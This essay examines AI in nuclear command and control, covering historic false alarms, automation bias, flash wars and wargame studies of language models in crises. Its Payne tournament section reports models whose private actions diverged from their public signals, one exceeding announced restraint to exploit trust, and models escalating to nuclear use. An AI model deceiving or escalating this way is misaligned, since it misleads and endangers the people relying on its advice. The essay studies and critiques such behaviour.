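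Using the existing minutes better seems more promising. Ford suspects that an American president would have to choose from a limited set of ready-made attack plans, with little chance to change it. If the president wanted to spare certain targets, staff could hardly draw up a new plan and estimate the deaths in seven minutes, but software might. Chambers and colleagues found in 2019 that in the most rushed cases a president would probably be briefed by voice or video call, without the visual aids that officials have for hurricanes. A tool to improve this was already in development.

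Ford accepts that overloaded people may approve whatever the software proposes. But he argues that AI only has to improve on a very poor process, because a president in this situation will never have hours and a roomful of experts. That is persuasive as far as it goes, but better options could also make an attack easier to order. A president who finds every option crude has a reason to wait, and a plan expected to kill fewer people would weaken that reason.

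Leaders have much more time before a missile is launched. Chambers and colleagues recommend looking harder for signs that an enemy is preparing a nuclear strike, which could let the discussion start much earlier. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the United States is adding AI to systems that predict launches and identify what to disrupt beforehand, which planners call "left of launch" work. The magazine draws on contracts, government documents and commanders' statements, so its account is partly inference.

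AI is likely to be least reliable when predicting whether an adversary will attack. According to SIPRI's paper, software can predict a missile's impact point well, because physics governs it, but may fail when it has to infer intentions from behaviour. A prediction of attack also invites preemption in a way that a satellite report of missiles in flight does not, because a government that believes it has six hours' notice can use the time to check the evidence or to strike first.

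### When saved minutes reach the leader

Better warning of an attack has put leaders under time pressure before. In the early 1960s, new radars gave American commanders about 15 minutes' notice of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. Satellites later added roughly ten minutes. The White House science adviser Jerome Wiesner had noted in 1959 that detecting missiles as they launched would give the United States time to fire its own missiles before they were destroyed. Leaders would have only minutes to use this option, a deadline they would not have faced if they planned to retaliate only after an attack had landed.

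If machines save time, the leader has longer to decide, provided the deadline stays the same and the military doesn't use the time for something else. The leader loses that extra time if the adversary can bring the deadline forward. Under Blair's procedures, a missile that arrived in 15 minutes would leave 15 − 10 − 10 = −5 minutes for deliberation. Saving four minutes would still leave −1, so the president could not launch all the land-based missiles in time even by deciding instantly.

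Chambers and colleagues expect advanced cruise missiles and fast manoeuvring weapons to reduce warning time. Blair thinks stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines off the American coast would probably go undetected for their entire flight. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan already have less warning time.

Conventional operations are different because speed relative to the enemy matters most. A commander who halves his planning time gains an advantage over an enemy who hasn't. If both sides halve it, neither gains an advantage, and both have half as long to notice a misunderstanding.

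Weapons that can survive an attack give leaders far more time than software can. Brown and Lewis propose that the president order the military to plan for retaliation over days, assuming that its forces may hold back at least that long. If the president trusted such a plan, the difference between seven and 11 minutes would hardly matter.

Some reformers would go further and make a quick launch physically impossible, for instance by storing warheads away from the missiles. The US government has resisted this because both sides might rush to make their weapons ready again in a crisis, and either might attack before the other had finished. The objection is fair against such measures, but much weaker against a plan that keeps the weapons ready and drops the expectation of firing them quickly.

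### Perimeter and the fear of decapitation

The Soviet Union worried more than the United States about decapitation, a strike that kills a country's leaders so that nobody can order retaliation. It responded with Perimeter, also called Dead Hand. Brown and Lewis say the Soviet government approved development of the system in 1974 and deployed it in 1985, although experts disagree about how it worked and whether it ever entered full service.

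In most accounts, Perimeter would detect signs of a nuclear attack and then try to contact the Soviet General Staff. If nobody answered, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets from heavily protected silos. These rockets carried radio equipment instead of warheads and would broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles from high altitude. Ford describes a more fully automatic system that would launch the remaining arsenal itself, though neither version needs machine learning. He believes Russia still has the automatic system in service.

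Perimeter could have made a Soviet leader more patient by assuring retaliation even if he were killed. A leader who expected an attack to kill him before he could give an order would otherwise have to act on the first uncertain warning, rather than wait to see whether the missiles were real. But sensors and communications could fail at the same time, and the system would then treat the accident as an attack.

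A state that fears decapitation therefore gains more from automation than a secure one does. Suppose automation guaranteed retaliation but added a small risk of accidental launch. A state that believes an enemy first strike has a 5% chance of preventing retaliation would gain at most five percentage points of assurance. A state that puts the chance at 60% would gain up to 60 points, and might accept the same risk of accident. These numbers are invented, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* reaches the same conclusion, suggesting that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be more tempted by automation than countries with secure forces. This is a prediction, since there is very little evidence yet about how militaries will use AI in nuclear systems.

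American behaviour fits the theory. The US Air Force decided against an uncrewed version of its new B-21 nuclear bomber, and the general in charge of its nuclear forces at the time said he liked having a "man in the loop". The United States did not need an uncrewed bomber to be able to retaliate, because it had submarines at sea that no enemy knew how to find.

### What is known about AI in nuclear command and control

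Shanahan (September 2025), a retired US Air Force general, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. But he thought AI was almost certain to enter neighbouring systems, such as those for intelligence and conventional operations. Leaders might then rely on AI's conclusions without knowing where they came from.

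The situation in the United States has since changed slightly. In 2024, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. In War on the Rocks (2026), they reported continuing progress on AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems, but said that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence and office work.

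General Anthony Cotton, the previous head of Strategic Command, testified in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority. Correll told a conference in August 2026 that the Pentagon was modernising nuclear command and control and integrating AI, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and software that watches one of them for hackers is very different from software that advises the president. Neither statement shows that AI is entering the chain that carries a launch order.

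Apart from Perimeter, the main evidence of Russian automation is Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously. Its development status is disputed, and a weapon that steers itself may still need a human to decide when to attack. The belief that Russia will automate more than the United States is inferred from Russia's Cold War history and its weaker conventional forces.

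Even less is public about China. It has agreed with the United States that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement leaves open what AI may do in warning and analysis. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, told ChinaTalk that how each country is integrating AI into its military is a well-kept secret. Shanahan warns that merely believing a state is reducing human oversight could be destabilising. A rival that suspected, even wrongly, that a state had an automated launch system would have to include the chance of a malfunction when estimating the chance of an attack.

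## Could a false alarm from a machine start a war?

American computers gave false warnings of nuclear attack at least three times between November 1979 and June 1980, and a Soviet satellite system did so in September 1983. People dismissed each warning within minutes, usually because other sensors showed nothing. AI could make false alarms rarer, but it could also make the remaining ones harder to recognise, especially if the same software interprets data from every sensor or if operators stop expecting it to be wrong. The danger is greatest in a crisis, when leaders already half expect an attack.

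### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, collected data from satellites and radars at a computer centre inside a mountain in Colorado. It passed its results to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. The table draws on *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), an investigation by US senators Hart and Goldwater, and *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

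| Date | False indication | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A missile launched from a submarine | A radar picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit |
| 9 November 1979 | A mass attack | Test data entered the live warning system |
| 15 March 1980 | A missile that might hit the United States | Soviet forces fired four missiles in training, one on an unusual path |
| 3 June 1980 | Changing numbers of missiles | A computer chip failed |
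| 6 June 1980 | Changing numbers of missiles | The fault recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it |

In the October case, one of three radars on the West Coast reported the launch "with high confidence", according to *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979), a memo by a White House military aide. A machine can assign high confidence to a false alarm because its input closely resembles a missile.

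The November alarm was more serious. A simulated Soviet attack, which NORAD used to test its computers, somehow appeared on the live display, and screens showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, though he was not aboard. In a memo that Odom forwarded as *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Harold Brown, the defence secretary, wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack. According to Brown, they judged the warning false in under six minutes.

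Later documents are hard to reconcile with Brown's memo. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 approaching missiles. If it did, there was no worse reaction because other command posts could see the sensor data for themselves.

The June failures began in the test messages that NORAD constantly sent to check its lines. These had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June, a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more 18 seconds later, then none, then land-based missiles. Bomber crews started their engines.

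Hart and Goldwater found that officers at every command post soon concluded the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and SAC and the Pentagon were seeing different figures. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) reports that when the fault recurred three days later, some bomber crews started their engines again, but officers handled it without another high-level conference.

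The error was easier to catch because it was random. If the fault had shown every command post the same plausible attack, only one of the three clues would have remained, which was that the sensors had detected no attack. Machine-learning systems could well fail in this more dangerous way, because they learn what an attack is supposed to look like, so their mistakes may look like one.

### How close the alarms came to war

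Hart and Goldwater denied that the June alarms had brought the United States close to nuclear war. Starting the engines only made the bombers more likely to survive, and many more steps were needed before an attack. The final stage of the warning procedure, a conference that includes the president, had never taken place.

One of these alarms may nevertheless have come close to reaching President Carter. The former defence secretary Robert Gates wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was a minute from calling the president when an aide rang to say that other systems showed no launches. Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, so the details may be unreliable. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) includes this story and a stronger objection by the political scientist Scott Sagan, who argued that the same alarm could have had worse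 results if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or if a political crisis had made officers more nervous.

The false alarm could have coincided with real launches. In March, less than three months before the chip failed, Soviet forces fired four missiles from near Japan. If the chip had failed that day, satellites would have been detecting real launches, and officers would have lost their best reason to disbelieve the computer.

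NORAD fixed the faults it found. It built a separate test centre for $16 million, changed the format of its routine messages and installed a screen that let its staff see, for the first time, what it was sending to other commands. But GAO warned that sensors could still mistake other things for an attack, because no system can cover every exception. Brown told Carter to expect another false alert from some unrelated fault and to rely on the people reading the data.

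### Petrov and the five missiles

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Tension was high, and the United States was preparing to put new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). The satellite system reported one American missile, then another, and soon five. Peace Magazine's reprint of the article, *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, says the system had already alerted the general staff automatically. Petrov could not keep the alarm secret, but he could tell his superiors whether to believe it. He judged it false in less than five minutes.

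Petrov was right. The satellites had seen sunlight reflecting off clouds, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77*. He thought that a real American first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew the warning system unusually well. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) says he was a software engineer who spent most of his time adjusting its programs, and that the system had entered service the year before the alarm without being fully ready.

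Ground radar had not confirmed a launch either, and Petrov trusted the radar more than the satellites. That was weaker evidence than it sounds, because radar would have shown nothing in the first few minutes of a real attack. Petrov admits in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015) that he was far from certain.

The popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is probably exaggerated. Soviet forces at the time relied mainly on surviving an attack and then retaliating, so a report that the missiles were real might not have led to a launch. But Petrov had little personal reason to doubt the computer. He told the BBC, in *Stanislav Petrov*, that nobody would have criticised him for passing the warning on as genuine.

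Petrov knew his system's weaknesses because he helped maintain it. A modern operator may find it harder to judge an alarm false, as he did, because AI systems seldom reveal how they reach their conclusions. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) also raises this problem.

### RYAN and the search for signs of war

Satellites and radars detect missiles in flight, but the Soviet KGB was trying to detect an attack before it began. From 1981 its "main objective" was not to miss Western preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech by its chairman, Yuri Andropov, published by the National Security Archive (2018). The programme for collecting signs of such preparations became known as RYAN.

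Anyone ordered not to miss a warning sign has to accept false alarms. Schelling's model of warning systems has the same trade-off, but a radar operator can wait to see whether the missiles also appear on a second screen, while an intelligence officer who sees unusual activity at a defence ministry has no comparable check. The activity might mean war, an exercise, or a worried government responding to Soviet preparations.

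Soviet fears peaked around a NATO exercise in late 1983. The Archive's documents show that senior people in Soviet intelligence, the armed forces and the Politburo feared, to varying degrees, that the West might use the exercise as cover for a first strike. A 1984 US intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war, despite their elaborate military reaction. But a presidential advisory board took the fears more seriously in 1990, writing that the United States may have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger", as reported in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015).

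The later documents support the board's view that the fear was genuine, but they do not show that Soviet leaders were about to attack. AI software used for a similar search could report more signs of war simply because it can search more data, and each report would add to the fear that led the government to start searching.

### When an alarm deserves belief

How far to trust an alarm depends partly on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. Let p be that probability, h the share of real attacks that the detector catches, and f the share of checks without an attack that produce a false alarm. The probability that an alarm is real is

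hp / (hp + f(1 − p)).

Suppose a detector misses 1 attack in 1,000 and gives 1 false alarm in 10,000 checks, and the chance of an attack at each check is 1 in 10 million. In 10 billion checks, there would be 1,000 attacks. The detector would catch 999 of them but would also give about a million false alarms. Even with a detector this accurate, only about 0.1% of alarms would be real.

If a crisis makes leaders put the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000, they would expect 9,990 real alarms and 999 false ones in 10 million checks. They would then judge any alarm about 91% likely to be real, even though the detector has not changed. A government with a preemption threshold of 40% would be far below it in the first case but far above it in this one.

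The table adds a second sensor with the same accuracy, whose errors have nothing to do with those of the first.

| Believed chance of attack at each check | First sensor gives an alarm | Second sensor agrees | Second sensor shows nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 91% | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 99.9% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 99.999% | 1% |

The bottom row shows why independent sensors are valuable. Even leaders in a severe crisis should think an attack very unlikely if a second sensor that ought to have detected it shows nothing. But the calculation fails if the same software processes data from both sensors and can misread both in the same way. It also fails if the software merges the data into a single score, because the operator may never learn that the sensors disagreed.

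These probabilities are invented, and their meaning depends on how often the system checks. At one check a minute, the detector would give about 53 false alarms a year. That is close to the historical record. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America in 1979 and another 69 in the first half of 1980. None of the threats turned out to be an attack. A 1 in 10 million chance each minute would mean an attack about every 19 years, which looks too high, so a peacetime alarm probably deserves even less belief than the table suggests. A 1 in 1,000 chance each minute would mean roughly a three-in-four chance of an attack within a day. Leaders would have to be extremely frightened to believe that, but in the middle row, much milder fear already makes an alarm 90 times more credible than in peacetime.

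Leaders can also fear an attack without good reason. If they believe the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 10 million, they will treat the alarm as 91% likely to be real and be wrong almost every time. AI could make this mistake more likely if one program warned them of a coming attack, another reported missiles, and both relied on the same false data. The leaders would mistake one piece of evidence for two.

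### Training without attacks

Machine-learning systems have few real nuclear crises to learn from, and a large nuclear attack has never happened. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* concludes that any AI for nuclear early warning would have to learn from simulated attacks, which raises the risk of an accident or a hidden flaw.

Software can learn what a missile looks like from real data. American satellites compared the heat of a possible launch with the heat they had recorded from earlier Soviet missiles, and countries test missiles often enough to provide more recordings. Far less data exists for teaching software to tell a test from an attack, or to recognise an attack that an enemy has designed to look like something else.

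The lack of examples also makes the system hard to test. A useless program that always reported "no attack" would have a perfect record since the first warning satellite was launched. To show that a detector misses only 1 attack in 1,000, engineers would need thousands of attacks. They can simulate them, but that tests how well the software recognises what the simulation's designers imagined. Petrov similarly assumed that an American attack would be huge. His assumption happened to give the right answer, but it could have led him to dismiss a small strike aimed at killing the Soviet leadership.

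Engineers have plenty of peacetime data on false alarms, but the data may not predict how often the system will fail in a crisis. Both sides would then be moving their forces in ways the software had rarely encountered, and an enemy might be trying to deceive it.

### The trouble with a reliable machine

Brown's answer to false alarms was human judgement, which works only if people keep using it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output against other evidence. In an experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, participants who did a monitoring task without an automated aid did better than those who had a very reliable but imperfect one. Those with the aid missed events that it did not flag, and followed its advice even when their training and other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

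Greater familiarity with AI may help, but a little knowledge can do harm. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, and Lauren Kahn found that people with low levels of AI knowledge and experience tended to be overconfident in AI and were more prone to automation bias.

None of this research tested missile-warning officers, and history gives some reason for optimism. In 1979, 1980 and 1983, trained people doubted their computers under great pressure. But their systems often went wrong, which gave them practice in doubting. After the November 1979 alarm, Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote that such alerts were not rare and that officials' "complacency" about them disturbed him. An operator who rarely sees an error may instead be too ready to believe a false alarm.

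A more accurate warning system could therefore lead its operators to believe false alarms more often. In a made-up example, an old system gives 50 false alarms a year and its operators believe 1 in 1,000 of them, or about one every 20 years. A new system gives only one false alarm a year, but its operators have come to trust it and believe 1 in 10, or about one every ten years. Estimating the risk therefore requires knowing how readily operators believe false alarms, as well as how accurate the software is. Training could keep operators more sceptical than in this example, for instance by regularly showing them convincing false alarms during exercises.

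Too much doubt is also dangerous. Horowitz notes that people who distrust a good system may ignore it when it correctly identifies a warning as false. Hart and Goldwater had a worse worry, that officers who had just been dealing with stray data might not have recognised a real attack if one had followed. An enemy who knew this could deliberately cause false alarms before attacking.

### Flash war

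The errors so far have involved one side's machines. A "flash war" would begin if two sides' automated systems reacted to each other faster than people could intervene. The name recalls the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within an hour as automated trading programs reacted to the market and to one another.

Johnson (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, imagines how this might happen in 2030. A Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel. China's software interprets the collision as deliberate and recommends sending drones and preparing missile defences. Taiwan's software reads those steps as aggression and deploys coastal missiles automatically, which China's software takes as further evidence of hostility. Within 48 hours the two sides are in a limited nuclear exchange. (Taiwan has no nuclear weapons,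 so the story must involve another country, though Johnson doesn't say which.)

If each side answers every move with one 20% stronger, the tenth response is about six times as strong as the original incident. If each response is 20% weaker, the tenth is about a tenth as strong. Whether the conflict grows or fades depends on the strength of each response, not its speed. But speed determines whether ten responses take ten days or ten minutes, and so whether anyone has time to notice the pattern and stop it.

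A flash war is less likely than a stock-market flash crash, because trading programs already have permission to buy and sell and their trades take effect almost instantly, whereas ships and aircraft take hours to move and commanders usually have to approve an attack. But a flash war would be much harder to end. An exchange can suspend trading and cancel some trades, but no neutral operator can pause both armies, and nobody can undo a missile strike. The analogy with the stock market fits best where machines have to respond within seconds, as in missile defence or the defence of computer networks.

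Johnson's scenario is fictional, and it depends on people failing to use the time they have as well as on fast machines. Forty-eight hours is long enough for leaders to telephone each other. He also cites a Taiwan war game from which CNAS, a Washington research institute, concluded that escalation could spiral because each side crossed red lines it did not know about. This can happen without AI, but automated responses would leave less time to discover the misunderstanding.

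After the June 1980 alarms, journalists asked the Pentagon whether a similar spiral could start if Soviet officers saw American forces going on alert and raised their own alert in response. An official could only say he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as America's. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had already told Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The US government replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable".

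In June 1980 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's most senior officers, ordered commanders not to raise readiness or move forces in response to computer-generated warnings without further confirmation. A similar rule for AI would stop the cycle of each side reacting to the other, but it would leave forces exposed for longer if the attack were real. Countries with secure submarines could accept that risk more easily than those without them.

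## Would language models escalate a crisis?

Language models have escalated in most simulated crises that researchers have given them. In the best-known study, at least one side reached the level of nuclear attack in 95% of games. This is weaker evidence about real crises than it sounds, because the game rewarded escalation and no humans played it for comparison. When a larger study put single questions to eight models, each recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, though they recommended nuclear threats much more often. The same model also often gives different advice when asked the same question again, which is the more practical worry.

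### How the games work

In a wargame, players act as governments or commanders and decide how to respond to an invented crisis. To put a language model in a player's place, researchers give it a list of actions and a briefing about its country, its forces and what has happened so far. The model writes out its reasoning and picks an action. A program works out the consequences, adds them to the briefing and prompts the model for its next move. Researchers have to repeat the game because a model can respond differently to the same briefing each time. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) notes that being able to repeat games also appeals to military planners, who can run far more of them with models than with people alone.

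Researchers compare games by scoring each action's severity. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used a ladder of 30 actions, some of which appear below. Payne gave the models the descriptions but not the scores.

| Score | Action | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| −95 | Complete surrender | Unconditional withdrawal, with reparations |
| 0 | Return to start line | Forces go back to where they were before the crisis |
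| 100 | Maximum conventional effort | All-out war without nuclear weapons |
| 175 | Nuclear posturing | Moving tactical nuclear weapons forward |
| 450 | Limited nuclear use | A tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 725 | Expanded nuclear campaign | Several tactical strikes |
| 850 | Strategic nuclear threat | Aiming at major cities and demanding surrender |
| 950 | Final nuclear warning | Preparing a strategic strike as a last chance |
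| 1,000 | Strategic nuclear war | Attacking the capital and other cities |

Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for military targets in or near the fighting, and strategic ones for the enemy's homeland. A threat to destroy cities scores higher on this ladder than several actual tactical strikes, which affects how to read the 95% figure.

### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues simulated eight invented countries. In each game, one model made every country's decisions. Over 14 simulated days, each country chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Some games began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no conflict. The five models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, all showed some escalation, and most escalated even from a peaceful start. The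 countries tended to arm against one another, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and hard to predict. But no humans played, and Rivera and colleagues cautioned that the wording of their instructions had probably affected the results.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with human experts. They had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and three OpenAI models play the same game, advising a US president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. In the second move, the players had to respond after a new AI-enabled American weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The more capable models resembled the experts less. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o.

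This study's results were mixed, although Payne summarises them as showing that models were significantly more aggressive than people. In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon do the targeting.

Two smaller findings seem more worrying for anyone who wants a model's advice. When the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, possibly because protecting American lives ranked higher on the list. It also made no significant difference whether the researchers described the simulated advisers as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, so a staff that asked one of these models to argue both sides of a decision might have got much the same discussion for each.

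### Payne's nuclear tournament

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, ran war games in which newer models led nuclear-armed countries. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all. One player led Alpha, which had the better nuclear forces, and the other led Beta, which had the bigger army. The two countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

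In each turn, the model assessed the situation, including its opponent's credibility, and then predicted the opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match, so it could announce restraint and then attack. Both sides moved at the same time. Any action on the nuclear part of the ladder had a 5–15% chance of accidentally moving up one to three rungs, and only the side that had the accident was told it was one.

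| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that matched the signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Games in which it reached 450 or more | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games in which it reached 850 or more | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Games in which it reached 1,000 | 0% | 14% | 7% |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

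(The wins leave out games in which a model played itself.)

Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels, but between 200 and 500 it went further than it had announced in 70% of cases, a difference that its average obscures. Payne interprets this as cunning, a way of building trust and then exploiting it. Claude's written reasoning supports his interpretation, though he accepts that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice.

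No model made a concession in any game, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, from symbolic gestures to surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return to the start line, which accounted for about 7% of choices. Payne counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only 27% of them.

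### What the 95% figure counts

Payne writes that 95% of games, or 20 of 21, saw tactical nuclear use. That counts every game where either side reached 450 or higher, including threats at 850 and 950 as well as actual strikes. It also includes actions that accidents had raised to that level. Payne mentions three times when a model made a strategic threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon. If those were three separate games and neither side used one later, then 17 games had actual nuclear use, or 81%, which is still very high.

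Press accounts have overstated the figure further. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), an essay otherwise sceptical of such research, says the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". But the players made 658 choices over the tournament's 329 turns, and Payne counts only 28 at 450 or above, excluding choices on the last turn of each game. Even if both sides had gone that high on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70, or about 11% of choices.

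All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because accidents escalated its choices, from a final warning in one case and from a campaign of tactical strikes in the other.

### Deadlines, stories and rules

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when a game had a deadline. Its median peak was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It reached 450 in one of the six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn, chose a limited nuclear strike because "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and won the game.

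Payne concludes that a model which looks restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another, so testers should vary the time pressure. That seems right, but these games also had more alarming stories than the others, and he acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the story from that of the time pressure. The game in which Gemini chose all-out war came with a briefing that the enemy might launch within hours, that the side which struck first would probably survive, and that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". The briefing puts the chance of an enemy attack near 100% and makes being struck first as bad as it could be. A player who believed it would strike at almost any preemption threshold.

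In its game with this briefing, Claude pointed out that the intelligence was only moderately reliable, opened by returning to the start line, and eventually won.

The rules probably matter even more than the stories. The side that chose the higher rung generally gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. Mutual destruction happened only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn. The models never conceded, and Payne suggests this was because of their training or because they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that conceding lost them territory without gaining anything in return.

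GPT-5.2's games without a deadline are the best evidence that the rules do not fully explain how the models behaved. The scoring was the same, but GPT-5.2 held back and lost all four games against other models. Payne suspects that this comes from training in which human raters reward harmless answers, but he cannot check that from outside OpenAI. Its opponents learned that they could safely escalate against it, so an adviser that always recommends restraint can also be dangerous.

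### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models with single questions instead of a game. The team came from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, and two of its international relations experts wrote 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 concern escalation in a crisis, and 25 each concern arms control, stopping another country's nuclear programme, and building nuclear weapons. The team varied which real country was making the decision and sometimes added sentences to raise the stakes, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models answered each prompt five times.

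The escalation questions had five possible answers: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force and using nuclear force. None counts as correct. The main measure is the share of replies that chose either nuclear option. It ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models, compared with 40% if answers were chosen at random. Almost all of the nuclear replies recommended threatening force rather than using it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it most often, at 1.9%, but was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation.

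GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies, so their results can be roughly compared. When the benchmark added sentences saying that the country's survival was in danger and a strategic nuclear strike was possible, GPT-5.2 chose nuclear options only 4.2 percentage points more often. The benchmark had no deadline and nothing to win, so it was a much milder test than Payne's. But the small effect suggests that the deadline and scoring in Payne's study contributed a lot to GPT-5.2's transformation, and that talk of national survival contributed less.

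Which country was deciding made more difference than the added sentences. Averaged across the models, the nuclear share was 31% when North Korea was deciding and 10% when the United States was. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some countries have doctrines that threaten early nuclear use.

The answer choices also affected the results. GLM and Gemini refused to cooperate with arms control about 70% of the time when they could only choose whether or not to cooperate. In a small follow-up that added "none of the above", the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control replies, and all 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions. They chose it much less often on the escalation questions.

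The most useful finding for a military staff is that the models often gave different answers to the same prompt. A model's five replies all matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% its replies included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of recommending a nuclear option each time it is asked. If five officers separately ask it the same question, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them gets a nuclear recommendation, and that officer may never learn what the others were told. Consistency does not guarantee caution, since Gemini was both the most consistent model on these questions and the one that recommended nuclear use most often.

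### How far the results carry over

A model does not seem to have a fixed willingness to use nuclear weapons that a test could measure. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put models in charge of the only nuclear-armed country in a dispute, gave them nine fixed rounds of rising tension, and let them decide the tenth. Only the language varied. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

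The models may also have been playing fictional characters. Payne's briefing gave Beta's leader a reputation for unpredictability and a decision style of "intuitive with bravado", a phrase Gemini repeated when it explained its strategy. Payne replies that each model kept its own style whichever country it led, so the assigned character cannot be the whole explanation. This is a good argument that the roles don't explain the differences between models, but a weaker one against the claim that all three were writing Cold War fiction.

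A bigger problem is that no humans played Payne's game, and Jensen and colleagues did not collect human answers either. People who had to win on territory by turn 15 might have escalated too. Neither study can therefore support the *New York Post*'s claim that AI models are "more willing to start nuclear war than human counterparts", which AI Frontiers calls accurate.

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models with human results in four simulations of real-world crises. The models chose much as people did in the first rounds but diverged from them later. They explained their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation, with little adversarial reasoning, which is nearly the opposite of what Payne found. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tests models on a dispute over Greenland and compares their choices with how governments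 behaved in superpower territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses models to explore theories of conflict without assuming that the models behave like states.

Even a good comparison with human players would be limited because nobody dies in a wargame. Payne thinks fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that models may lack that restraint. This is plausible, but human players in a simulation are not in real danger either. The results also apply only to the versions tested, and Payne expected newer models to replace his three quickly.

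### Advice before the decision

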